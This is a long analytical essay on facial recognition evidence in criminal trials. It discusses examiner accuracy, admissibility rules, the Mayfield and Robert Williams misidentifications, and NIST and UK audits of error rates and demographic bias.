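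*Interagency Use of Facial Recognition* (2013), a set of conference slides from the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, describes face recognition as measuring facial structure, including the distances between the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. This was probably a simplification, since many systems of that period also compared skin texture. But the description suggests that the people who ran FACES thought it compared features they could name.

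The analyst's ignorance therefore probably did not come from the change to embeddings. Her office had told researchers that it had been unable to validate FACES and could not say how the system made a match. She would have known no more if the software had measured only the distance between Lynch's eyes, because nobody had told her what it measured or how the stars worked.

The change to embeddings affects the developer's testimony much more. An engineer from MorphoTrust might have been able to tell the jury which measurements produced Lynch's star rating, and an opposing expert could then have repeated them on the blurred photograph. An engineer who built an embedding system could not give that answer even if the company waived its trade secrets. This difference did not affect Lynch's trial because no developer testified.

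### Reasons for somebody else's conclusion

Prosecutors who want a witness to explain a face match will usually prefer a facial examiner, who can enlarge the two photographs and point to similarities. Suppose the examiner in the robbery case testifies that both men have attached earlobes and a small scar through the left eyebrow. This testimony explains the examiner's own opinion, but the jury may take it as an explanation of why the software chose the defendant. The software may have scored the defendant highly because he and the robber wore similar glasses.

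Cross-examination is less useful when an examiner's visual comparison stands in for an explanation of the software's score. If the defence proves that a scar the examiner relied on is a shadow, the examiner's opinion is weaker, but the score stays the same. If the defence proves that the software performs badly on ceiling-camera footage, the examiner can reply that they compared the images by eye. Prosecutors benefit somewhat from both the software's reputation for accuracy and the examiner's reasons, although those reasons don't explain what the software did. Software that generates explanations might solve this problem, but only if the explanations describe what produced the score.

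The examiner's opinion can still be good evidence. It would be most valuable if the examiner didn't know the score or the suspect's criminal record, and had examined the probe before seeing any candidates. Even then, the opinion, like a witness's choice from a line-up, wouldn't be fully independent of the search.

American courts already object when one person testifies about another's forensic work, because the Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. On 2 December 2026, the Minnesota Supreme Court ordered a new trial for a man convicted of a fatal shooting, because a scientist who had not performed the DNA tests testified about them. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Fridley murder conviction overturned*, reports that those tests had tied him to the murder weapon.

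A facial examiner who vouches for a similarity score is in some ways further from the work than that scientist, who could at least have known how to do the tests. But the defence could have questioned the missing DNA analyst, whereas courts have generally not treated a machine's raw output as a statement by a witness. The right to confrontation may therefore bring the operator to court without giving the jury an explanation of the score.

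### How accurate the human comparison is

If the examiner's opinion is the only one with reasons a jury can follow, its accuracy matters a great deal. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, David White and colleagues (2015) tested people on candidate lists that software had selected from a large database of passport photographs. Participants had to decide which candidate, if any, was the person in the probe image.

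Student participants made errors on more than half of the lists with adult faces and more than 60 per cent of those with children's faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points, but their error rate was still substantial.

The experiment suggests that practice alone does little for accuracy, perhaps because a passport officer who misses a fraud rarely finds out. The examiners' better results might come from their training, but might also reflect who chooses the job and who gets hired. A defence lawyer should therefore ask for an operator's scores on tests with known answers rather than rely on years of service.

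P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, gave 20 difficult pairs of faces to 184 people, including 57 facial examiners. Participants rated how sure they were that each pair showed the same person or different people. The study measured accuracy as the probability that a participant rated a same-person pair above a different-person pair, so guessing would score 0.5.

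The median score was 0.93 for facial examiners, 0.76 for fingerprint examiners and 0.68 for students. Of four deep networks tested on the same pairs, one from 2015 scored 0.68, the same as the median student, and the best, from 2017, scored 0.96. These scores are not error rates, although the ACLU's brief in *Lynch* summarises the study as showing that trained specialists misidentify people about 10 per cent of the time. How often an examiner would wrongly identify someone depends on how sure they have to be before declaring a match.

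These results are encouraging about how well good examiners can compare two photographs when they have plenty of time. Those in the study had up to three months and their usual tools, whereas a police analyst may have a few minutes and a list of lookalikes. Combining one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. But the examiner and the algorithm had judged the pairs separately before the researchers combined their ratings. An examiner who already knows that the software ranked the defendant first may repeat the software's mistake.

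In Florida, FACES users could qualify by completing six self-paced online modules within 15 days. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office told them, "YOU… determine what a match is". The office was right to make users responsible for the decision, but the training was short for such a difficult judgement. Goldberg notes that many agencies expect fingerprint examiners to hold a four-year degree and a professional certificate, while the United States has no national training requirement for face analysts.

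### When software changes an examiner's mind

*State v. Ghigliotty* (2020), a New Jersey case, suggests how a court might respond when a human opinion depends on a machine. A firearms examiner changed his conclusion about a bullet from a murder after studying images from BULLETTRAX, a system that maps a bullet's surface in three dimensions. The prosecution planned to present the new conclusion as the examiner's own opinion, but an appeals court upheld an order for a *Frye* hearing on whether the technology was scientifically reliable.

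The same reasoning could apply to a facial examiner who found a comparison inconclusive until the software ranked the defendant first. The defence could argue that the ranking had become part of the examiner's method, so the judge should assess the software as well as the examiner. To argue this, the defence would need dated notes of what the examiner thought before and after seeing the ranking.

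The bullet case was easier in one respect, because BULLETTRAX gave the examiner a picture and an opposing expert could look for the same scratches on the bullet itself. A face search gives the examiner a score and a rank, neither of which shows any part of the face. The examiner couldn't check that output against the photographs in the same way, so a judge might have more reason to test the face software.

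### The hearing in Minnesota

Minnesota has tested face recognition at an admissibility hearing. *Out of the Frye Pan and Into the Fire*, a guide from the law firm Robins Kaplan, explains the two-part *Frye-Mack* test that the state's courts use. The relevant scientists must generally accept the technique, and the evidence must have a scientifically reliable foundation. The second part matters for face searches because a technique can be generally accepted and still perform badly on a particular kind of image.

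Manjeet Rege, a professor of data science, testified at a *Frye-Mack* hearing in Ramsey County, apparently in *State v. Archambault*, where the judge excluded a face search as unreliable. In *Why Facial Recognition Deserves a Role in Criminal Investigations*, Rege argues that the technology is well established and that scientists have extensively reviewed its underlying principles. Courts still hear from eyewitnesses and fingerprint examiners, who also make mistakes.

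But Rege, who defended the science, would use face recognition only to find leads, with trained officers reviewing the candidates, and not as standalone proof of identity in court, the use that mattered most to a jury. The judge's ruling is consistent with this position, since excluding a match from trial doesn't stop detectives from using the software to find suspects.

Fingerprint evidence had passed the same test in *State v. Dixon* (2012), a burglary case. After a four-day hearing, the trial judge found that experts generally accepted the examiner's method of comparing ridges, and Judge Stoneburner of the state's appeals court upheld the decision. The examiner was allowed to claim "reasonable scientific certainty". That phrase may have been too strong, given how often examiners disagree about which minutiae are present. But the examiner had made the comparison personally and could defend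 each step, which no witness can do for an embedding system's score.

### A federal rule for evidence without an expert

Rule 702 sets standards for expert witnesses, so a lawyer might try to avoid them by presenting a computer's output without an expert. In August 2025, the federal judiciary's rules committee published proposed Rule 707 to prevent this. If a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert, and Rule 702 would have applied to the same evidence from a witness, the judge could admit it only if it met Rule 702's standards. The proposal exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

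Under this rule, a prosecutor who offered a similarity score would have to show that the software was reliable and that the police had used it reliably. Evidence that the software usually finds the right person in a mugshot gallery would not be enough if the probe was a heavily edited still from a ceiling camera. But the prosecutor might be able to prove reliability with documents alone, which would leave the defence with nobody to cross-examine.

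Some critics thought the proposal unnecessary, because judges could already apply Rule 702 to machine output or insist on an expert. Others feared that it would encourage lawyers to do without experts by showing them how. The exemption for simple instruments was also hard to define, since a digital thermometer and a breathalyser both contain software, and nobody could say exactly which instruments counted as simple. The rules committees decided in May and June 2026 not to advance the proposal.

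Rule 707 would have done little for someone in Lynch's position even if Florida had copied it. It would apply only when a party offered machine output as evidence, and Lynch's prosecutors relied on the detectives instead. In The Champion's *Challenging Facial Recognition Software in Criminal Court* (2019), Kaitlin Jackson suggests a different kind of hearing for such cases. The defence would argue that the search made a mistaken eyewitness identification more likely by giving the witness a lookalike to choose. If the judge found the software unreliable, the remedy would be to exclude the eyewitness identification.

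An outside scientist could then testify about the software even if the prosecution never mentioned it at trial. Jackson acknowledges that the law gives defendants no right to such a hearing and lets police choose people for a line-up by almost any method, including a psychic's advice. A reasonable defense of the proposal is that a psychic who picks a name at random is unlikely to pick someone who looks like the robber. Face recognition software is much more likely to do so, and it gets better at finding lookalikes as it becomes more accurate.

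## Tracing a wrong identification to its cause

Suppose the man charged with the shop robbery proves that he was at work in another city at the time. The police now know that the identification was wrong, but not how it went wrong. Error attribution means establishing which component or person caused a wrong identification, and why.

An investigator can often find which component caused the error by changing one thing at a time. If the software lists the innocent man when it searches with the edited probe but not with the original still, the editing contributed to the error. If the robber was not in the gallery and the software had no threshold, the search could only return innocent people, even though the algorithm worked as designed. The investigator can establish this without knowing how the software compares faces.

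It is harder to explain why the software scored those two faces as similar. Perhaps both men wore heavy glasses, or a shadow made the robber's jaw look like the innocent man's. Knowing the cause would help people other than this defendant, because if glasses caused the error, the police could review other cases in which the probe showed someone wearing them. If they know only that the algorithm gave the wrong man a high score, they can't tell which other cases have the same fault.

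Investigators have examined a false fingerprint identification from 2004 and a false face match from 2019 in some detail. They could explain the resemblance between the fingerprints, but not why the software matched the faces.

### A fingerprint from Madrid

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van, and the FBI received digital images of the fingerprints on the bag. *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, a chapter of the US Justice Department's inquiry, describes what the FBI did with the images.

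Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, marked seven minutiae on one of the prints and searched databases covering more than 47 million people. The search of the criminal file returned 20 candidates. Green decided the fourth was a match and, following normal practice, did not compare the others. The match was Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose prints were on file because of a dismissed charge from his teens. A second examiner verified the match and a unit chief agreed.

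On 13 April, the Spanish police reported that their comparison of the two prints was negative. Two days later, the FBI laboratory told the bureau's counterterrorism division that it was "absolutely confident" in the identification, without having found out why the Spanish police disagreed. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) gives the dates that follow. Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. A court-appointed expert also attributed the print to him. On 19 May, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print came from an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield was released the next day.

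### Ten real resemblances and five imaginary ones

Green had charted 15 minutiae that the print on the bag seemed to share with Mayfield's. In *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, the investigators could check each one against Daoud's finger, which had actually touched the bag.

| What Daoud's finger showed | Number of Green's 15 points |
|---|---|
| A minutia of the type Green had recorded | 3 |
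| A minutia of a different type, such as a fork instead of an ending | 7 |
| No minutia | 5 |

The prints looked alike because of the first ten points, where Mayfield's and Daoud's fingers really did have minutiae in similar positions, with the same number of ridges between them. The Inspector General found no published example of two different fingers sharing more than eight or nine such points in sequence.

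The size of the database made this kind of coincidence more likely. A search of millions of fingers picks out the prints most likely to confuse an examiner, so the software had worked as intended. One expert who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints against certified examiners recalled 25 to 30 false identifications, all but one involving candidates from a computer search.

The other five points were examiners' errors. Two were at the edge of the print, where the ridges continued beyond the area that had touched the bag. At a third, Green had recorded a ridge ending although the neighbouring ridges did not bend inwards. The defence examiner raised the same objection to point E in the invented example. In a written description reproduced in an appendix to the report, the FBI conceded that one supposed dot or short ridge looked like part of a continuous ridge in another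 of Mayfield's inked prints.

Green probably saw these five features because he had already seen Mayfield's print. None was among the seven minutiae he had marked for the search, before he knew of Mayfield. After the comparison, he also changed the type of four of those seven minutiae and moved another by a ridge, which brought them closer to Mayfield's print. Daoud's finger later showed that Green had been right the first time about four of the five he changed. This is strong evidence of bias, and it survived only because Green had to enter his marks to run the search. FBI rules did not require examiners to record what they saw in a latent print before they looked at a candidate.

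Without the five imaginary points, Green would have had 10, and the FBI required a supervisor's approval for any identification with fewer than 12. The Inspector General doubted that requiring approval would have prevented the error, because the likely supervisor was the unit chief, who had agreed with Green.

The examiners also relied on details much smaller than minutiae, such as pores and tiny dots between the ridges. The unit chief found one pair of dots "very persuasive". The dots appeared in one inked impression of Mayfield's finger, but not in another taken the same day or in the prints from his teenage arrest. None of the tiny details the examiners cited matched anything on Daoud's finger.

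The examiners explained away differences that should have made them doubt the match. The upper left of the latent print did not fit Mayfield's finger, and Green attributed the mismatch to a second touch. But the ridges ran consistently across the gap, and nobody found the misaligned ridges or change of pressure that a second touch usually leaves.

Some distances also did not match. Two minutiae were 1.52 mm apart on the bag and 1.09 mm apart on Mayfield's inked print. Green thought the finger had slipped or twisted. But of two other distances measured along the length of the finger, one was longer on the bag than on Mayfield's print and the other was shorter. The Inspector General's consultants did not think slipping could explain both.

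Experts did not agree about every feature. The Spanish police had objected that the lowest ridges curved upwards in the print on the bag but were flat or slightly mounded on Mayfield's finger. Two of the Inspector General's consultants thought this difference was important, and a third thought the print was too unclear there to rely on. But the experts could all look at the same ridges and explain why they disagreed.

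The FBI first blamed the error on an "image of substandard quality". The consultants rejected this explanation because the same digital image from which the FBI had misidentified Mayfield was good enough for them to correctly identify Daoud.

The Inspector General could not establish whether Green's conclusion had influenced the second examiner, who declined to be interviewed and left no notes of his reasoning. Members of an international panel thought the power of the computer match had biased Green. The Inspector General disagreed, because Green had searched seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match. Those searches show that Green did not accept whatever the computer returned, but they don't rule out some influence in Mayfield's case.

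### Ninth on one list and absent from another

In March 2019, Detroit police were looking for a man suspected of stealing from a Shinola shop. They could run face searches themselves, but they sent the case to the Michigan State Police, whose gallery also contained driving licence photographs. Two state employees later described the search under oath, in the ACLU's *Deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023) and the ACLU's *Deposition of Krystal Howard* (2023). Coulson was the examiner who ran the search, and Howard managed the unit when she testified.

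Coulson received three stills from Detroit. She chose one and cropped out other people, which left part of a shoulder in the corner. The system then ran three algorithms. The Rank One and NEC algorithms searched the state's gallery, which Howard said held around 50 million photographs, and each returned 243 candidates. The FBI's algorithm searched a separate gallery and returned nothing, and nobody asked why.

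A driving licence photograph of Robert Williams was ninth on Rank One's list. He was not among NEC's 243 candidates. Coulson knew this and testified that she did nothing with the information.

Coulson compared candidates with the still by eye and chose Williams. When a lawyer asked for her reasons, she listed many similarities, including the tip of his nose, the shape of his nostrils and the position of his ears, and said she "loved" his facial hair growth pattern. A senior colleague approved the choice after receiving only a report on Williams, not the lists of other candidates. Coulson reported him to Detroit as an investigative lead, which she distinguished from a positive identification.

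Detroit police then showed a shop security guard a line-up of six photographs that included Williams's. According to the ACLU's account in FOX 2 Detroit's *Father arrested after license "matches" surveillance in Detroit facial recognition software*, the guard had not witnessed the theft and picked Williams by comparing the photographs with the surveillance image. If so, the line-up only repeated Coulson's comparison with someone less trained, and did not test anyone's memory of the thief.

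Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. Open Casebook's *Excerpts from the Amended Complaint in Williams v. City of Detroit* calls this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest based on a false face match. Williams sued the city, its police chief and a detective in 2021, and the parties settled in 2024.

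### What the Michigan witnesses could explain

The depositions reveal several weaknesses in the procedure. The state had set no minimum score, so if an algorithm returned any candidates, it returned 243, however poorly the last one matched. Examiners recorded their reasons only for the person they selected. Coulson could not remember how many candidates she had compared, and the lawyers did not learn why she had passed over the eight people ranked above Williams.

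Coulson also missed a simple check, which was to open every photograph of the candidate. The system let examiners do this, but the rules did not require it and she didn't recall doing it. Howard believed that the gallery contained several photographs of Williams and that only one had appeared on Rank One's list. By contrast, the first five photographs on Rank One's list for Tybear Miles were all of him. A single hit among several photographs of the same man is a reason for caution, although Williams's other photographs may have been old or taken at a different angle.

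Neither witness explained why Rank One had placed Williams ninth. Howard said that scores went up to 1,000, and that a high score meant the algorithm had found several similar "facial points". That resembles the description of "nodal points" in *Arteaga* and may have been just as inaccurate. She said the vendor could better explain how the algorithms were set. Her unit received no training from DataWorks, which supplied the software, or from the makers of the algorithms.

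The depositions do not include Williams's score. Coulson said she did not look at scores, although they appeared directly below the photographs. Howard opened the search record while preparing to testify, almost four years after the search, so the score was probably still available.

The vendor had given Howard two version numbers for Rank One in February 2019, 1.23 and 1.25, and she could not tell which had produced the list. She also did not know the version of NEC's algorithm, but believed that the state had used the algorithm since 2001 and had never paid for updates.

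If she was right, NEC's algorithm was older than the deep networks that replaced engineered features. The state had acquired Rank One's algorithm in 2018 or 2019, so that one very probably used embeddings, though neither witness said so. NEC's algorithm may have correctly left Williams out only because it was bad at matching poor stills, so the result doesn't show that it measured something more sensible. Howard called NEC's algorithm "antiquated", and the state later replaced it, partly because a newer product had done better in NIST's tests.

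Neither woman had built the algorithm, and the lawyers never asked either of them why it had ranked Williams as it did, so the depositions don't prove that nobody could have explained the ranking. A developer from Rank One could at least have supplied the score. If the product used embeddings, though, the developer could have explained the ranking only in general terms.

An expert could dispute Coulson's reasons, such as the shape of the nostrils, in much the same way as Green's. But Rank One had put Williams on the list before Coulson compared the photographs.

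### An uneven comparison

The Mayfield and Williams inquiries also differ in ways unrelated to embeddings. Fingerprint ridges keep their arrangement for life, but a face changes with age, expression and light. The Inspector General explained a human conclusion, while the unanswered question about Williams is about a machine's ranking. The Inspector General's chapter on causes does not explain why the fingerprint software ranked three people above Mayfield.

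Comparing the two computer searches is fairer. The fingerprint search started from seven points that Green had marked. Even if the software's scoring formula was secret, an expert could lay those points over Mayfield's print and see which ones fitted. Rank One started from a photograph, and nobody could list the features it compared.

The two inquiries also differed greatly in effort. The Inspector General opened the Mayfield investigation in June 2004, hired three fingerprint consultants and published more than 270 pages in March 2006. Coulson and Howard testified for less than two and a half hours in total, in a lawsuit about who was liable. The Inspector General also had the prints of the man who touched the bag, while neither deposition identifies the Shinola thief. A longer inquiry with a photograph of the thief would have explained much more about the false match, but it still would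 have had no list of features like the one Green charted.

### Running the search again

An investigator who cannot interpret an embedding can still look for the cause of a wrong identification by changing something and repeating the search. Each test below needs records that the police may not have kept.

| Test | What it isolates | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original search exactly | Whether the reported result is accurate | The probe as searched, the software version and settings, and the gallery as it stood that day |
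| Use another still, crop or resolution | The effect of the image and the analyst's choices | The original footage, the uncropped still and a list of edits |
| Use another algorithm or version | Whether the error is peculiar to one product or release | Working copies of both, with the same probe and gallery |
| Remove the suspect and give the new list to fresh examiners | Whether examiners tend to find a suspect on any list | The full candidate list and the original instructions |
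| Add a photograph of the real culprit | Whether the culprit's absence from the gallery caused the error | A photograph of the culprit from about the time of the search |

An exact repeat should come first, because the other tests need a reliable starting point. In Williams's case, it might also show which version of Rank One the state used. If version 1.23 put him ninth and version 1.25 put him fortieth, the state probably used 1.23. The tester would have to leave out photographs added after March 2019, since Howard said the gallery had grown to about 55 million by 2023.

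Cropping the still should normally make little difference, because the software finds and aligns the face itself. A large change in the score would suggest that the software had misplaced the eyes or picked up someone else in the picture. Changing the resolution is more informative, because if slightly shrinking the still moved Williams from ninth to nine-hundredth, his original rank would have meant very little. But enlarging a still cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded, so the best way to find out whether a clearer image would have helped is to search with one of the two other stills Coulson had.

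NEC's algorithm searched the same gallery with the same still and did not list Williams, so the false lead depended partly on Rank One's algorithm. If several modern algorithms all ranked him highly, a poor still or a real resemblance would be the more likely cause. Even that would be uncertain, because separately trained networks may make the same mistakes.

Removing Williams from the gallery would not normally change anyone else's score, and the tenth candidate would move up to ninth. The new list is more useful for testing examiners. If examiners who knew nothing about the case often chose somebody from it, the procedure would be likely to produce a suspect whether or not the thief was on the list. If they usually chose nobody, Williams's resemblance to the man in the still would better explain Coulson's choice.

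Adding the thief's photograph to the gallery and repeating the search would help to separate a fault in the gallery from a fault in the ranking. If the original gallery had no photograph of him and the software now ranked him first, his absence would help to explain why the police had only innocent people to choose from. If the software still ranked Williams above him, the problem would be in the algorithm or the images.

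Several causes can also combine. Suppose a tester searches two stills with two versions of an algorithm that lists only the top 243 candidates, and an innocent man receives these invented ranks:

| | First still | Second still |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 9th | 600th |
| Version B | 800th | 900th |

The police had used the first still and version A of the software. Changing either one would have kept the man off the list, so dividing responsibility between them, say 60 per cent to the still and 40 per cent to the software, would make no sense.

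The invented results also do not explain the resemblance. The second still might differ from the first in lighting, expression and head angle, so the tester would know that the choice of still affected the man's rank but not which difference lowered it. Varying only the lighting would narrow the possibilities, but it would not produce a list of matching features like the one the Inspector General could check against Daoud's finger.

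The software version that ran the original search may be the hardest thing to obtain. Michigan paid for automatic updates when it acquired Rank One's algorithm. Updates improve future searches but may replace the version an investigator needs. If nobody keeps a working copy, the police cannot repeat the search, even with both photographs and the complete candidate list.

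## What auditors can test without readable features

Repeating a search can help explain one mistake. To count mistakes, an auditor runs thousands of searches with known answers, without needing to know what the numbers in an embedding mean.

### Sealed software and known faces

NIST's face recognition tests are the main example of such a black-box audit. Developers submit compiled software, which NIST can run but cannot read. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) covers 203 algorithms from 51 companies and one university. Its main test collection held 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. NIST knows which photographs show the same person, and it withholds the photographs from developers so that they cannot train on them.

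At a given threshold, the test measures two error rates:

miss rate = searches that fail to return the right person ÷ searches for people in the gallery

false alarm rate = searches that return anyone ÷ searches for people not in the gallery

A vendor can lower either the false match rate or the miss rate by changing the threshold, but this raises the other, so neither means much alone. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020) set the threshold so that only one in 1,000 searches for a person absent from the gallery returned anyone. At that setting, the two most accurate algorithms missed between 4 and 7 per cent of the people who were in the gallery.

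Later algorithms do better. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a miss rate of 0.15 per cent for NEC at a fixed false alarm rate. NIST's one-to-one test now includes more than 350 algorithms. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1* reports that Iris ID ranked no higher than 112th in any category. Its algorithm still missed only about 1 per cent of same-person pairs of border photographs, at a threshold that would falsely match one in a million pairs of different people.

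Auditors can also examine the photographs involved in errors. In a gallery of 640,000 people, one algorithm left the right person out of its first 50 candidates in only 58 of 154,549 searches. When NIST examined the remaining misses in its tests, it found photographs taken many years apart, bruised or bandaged faces, side views, a second face printed on a T-shirt and clerical errors in the identity labels. NIST could therefore say which kinds of photograph caused misses without naming any feature the software used.

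### Ten false candidates in ten million

If the software falsely matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search of ten million people, none of them the robber, returns about ten false candidates on average. The chance that it returns none is about 1 in 22,000. For only one such search in 1,000 to return a false candidate, the software would have to falsely match only one pair of strangers in ten billion.

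The best algorithms can approach that rate on good photographs. Grother and colleagues ran 331,254 searches for absent people against 26.1 million photographs, or about 8.6 trillion comparisons. At a threshold that allowed a false alarm in one search in 400, there would be about 828 false alarms:

828 ÷ 8,600,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 10 billion

The calculation assumes that the software compares the probe with every photograph in turn, and some products take shortcuts.

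These calculations protect no one if the police set no threshold, as in the search that led to Robert Williams, because the system then returns a full list of candidates even when the culprit is not in the database.

### What the NIST figures leave out

NIST tests prototypes from company laboratories, but police often run older algorithms. Versions from the same company can differ greatly. Grother and colleagues report that one NEC prototype missed twenty times as many people as another. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023), written for Williams's lawyers, dates Michigan's NEC algorithm to about 2011. A recent NIST score for NEC would therefore be almost no help in judging that search.

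The published results also do not cover a probe to which an analyst has added another man's chin. Local galleries may also be worse than NIST's. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that official reviewers in Scotland found a "sizeable portion" of custody photographs from 2019 to 2024 unusable for forensic face recognition. NIST also leaves out human reviewers, so its error rates do not cover an examiner's choice from the candidate list.

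Image quality may be the largest gap. One common measure is the number of pixels between the centres of the eyes. King estimated this distance for the still used to search for Williams and gave averages for several NIST collections.

| Photographs | Pixels between the eyes |
|---|---|
| NIST mugshots | 113 |
| NIST visa photographs | 69 |
| NIST webcam photographs | 38 |
| Still used in the Williams search | 17 to 20 |

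The face in the still was about 43 by 44 pixels, so the software probably had to enlarge it by estimating the missing pixels. The thief also wore a baseball cap and stood partly in shadow. King knew of no large test on faces that small. Vendors had told him that some products worked reliably at 35 pixels if the light and pose were good, but that false matches became much more likely below that. King recommends an automatic check that rejects such images before a search begins.

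King points out that NIST tells police to test their own software on their own images. A defendant should ask whether anyone has done so, because a high NIST ranking is weak evidence of how well the software identifies a blurred face under a cap.

### An audit of Britain's police database

The British government commissioned a test of the face-search software its police used. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results for version 5.5 of the database's Cognitec software.

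The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras and some police cadets. It added about 180,000 real custody photographs to the gallery, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs were in the gallery. For another 3,914 searches, it removed the volunteer's own photograph, so anyone the software returned was a false alarm.

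With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. False alarms depended heavily on the threshold and on who was in the probe.

| Threshold | Right person returned | False alarms: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
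| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The rate for Black men at a threshold of 0.80 was only 0.4 per cent, so an audit that combined men and women would have hidden the worst result. The Home Office says the software returned the right person in more than 99 per cent of searches at the setting police used. If so, the threshold was probably about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large. The Home Office says the bias arises in "a limited set of circumstances", which seems too mild.

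A false alarm can lead police to wrongly suspect someone in the gallery, rather than the person in the probe. Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe. The laboratory estimated that, at a threshold of 0.70 and with a mix of probes that followed British arrest figures, Black women would appear in about 1 per cent of the probes but make up 9 per cent of the false candidates ranked first. Their share of false candidates would probably be lower in practice, because the test gallery contained far more Black women than a typical police database.

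An audit like this can measure a disparity without explaining it. In 2019, King and his colleague Kevin Bowyer found that face software gave pairs of photographs of African Americans higher similarity scores than pairs of white people, whether the two photographs showed the same person or different people, so a single threshold produces more false matches among African Americans. Later that year, NIST found that false match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. King's team confirmed that darker skin was associated with more false matches but could not establish that it was the sole cause.

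A general upward shift in scores could explain why Asian volunteers in the British results had more false alarms and fewer misses than white volunteers, but it cannot explain why Black volunteers had more false alarms at a threshold of 0.80 and also more misses at 0.90. With features that people could name, an auditor might have checked whether one of them worked badly on darker skin. Without such features, the laboratory could report the pattern but recommend nothing more specific than a different threshold or different software.

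### How far the British results reach

The test had some of the same limits as NIST's. The volunteers' faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the laboratory excluded the operators' judgement from its results. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that police inspectors later found users submitting probes that were blurred or showed several faces. Some investigators did not know they were supposed to treat the results as intelligence, not evidence.

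The gallery was also about a hundred times smaller than the real one. If false matches rise in proportion to gallery size, a 2.7 per cent false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.80 becomes roughly three false candidates per search of 19 million photographs. There were no false alarms at 0.90, but a true rate of one in 1,300 would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of producing none in 3,914 independent searches. In the full database, that rate would mean a false alarm in about 8 per cent of searches. These figures are rough because the real gallery has a different mix of people and the searches reused the same 401 volunteers.

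The audit did cover the version of the software that the Home Office was using. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that version 5.5 came out in 2020 and that Cognitec had since reached version 5.9. The Home Office has bought a new algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant demographic variation.

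Police also have a reason to prefer a low threshold. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, says it had learned of the bias only the week before. A defendant whom police found through the database in 2024 could hardly have known to ask about it.

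### Bridges and the duty to check

Five years earlier, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales had told a police force that it must look for such bias. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged the force's use of cameras that scanned passers-by in Cardiff and compared their faces with a watchlist. The court found that the force had breached its equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes.

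The judges found that the force had never taken reasonable steps to discover whether the software was biased, though they did not find that it was. The manufacturer would not reveal the details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges thought this might be understandable, but the force could not pass its legal duty to a vendor.

An officer reviewed the cameras' alerts and saw no sign of bias. But the system deleted the faces of people it did not flag, so nobody knew how many men, women, Black people or white people had walked past. Without those totals, the force could not calculate a false alarm rate for any group.

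A black-box test can measure bias in facial recognition software without access to its training data, although Anil Jain, a biometrics researcher who gave evidence for Bridges, said that he could not assess discrimination without that data. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) describes how the National Physical Laboratory later tested the software used by South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. The laboratory counted errors among volunteers of known race, sex and age, so the vendor could keep its training data secret. The secrecy of the data was therefore a poor excuse for not testing, although a contract that forbids tests or their publication would be a real obstacle.

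### Why a score is not a confidence level

An audit gives error rates for a threshold, but a jury wants to know how strongly one score supports the case against one person. Witnesses in Williams's lawsuit sometimes called the score a "confidence score", a term that suggests the software had already calculated how strong the evidence was.

King's brief in *Miles* explains why it had not. As Fasciale summarises it, the similarities the software finds are "not tied to a statistical degree of confidence in the usual sense". The software computes a score from the two photographs alone, without taking into account how many people police searched, how often strangers in blurred stills look alike, or whether the suspect was in another city.

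In the British audit, the laboratory searched for Black women whose photographs it had removed from the gallery. One search in ten still returned somebody who scored above 0.80, so every one of those candidates was wrong. A juror might mistake a score of 0.80 for an 80 per cent chance that the candidate is the right person.

### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

A laboratory can convert a score into a likelihood ratio, like those that DNA programs report, if it has enough pairs of photographs known to show either the same person or different people. It runs the software on both kinds of pairs and compares how often each kind receives a score close to the defendant's.

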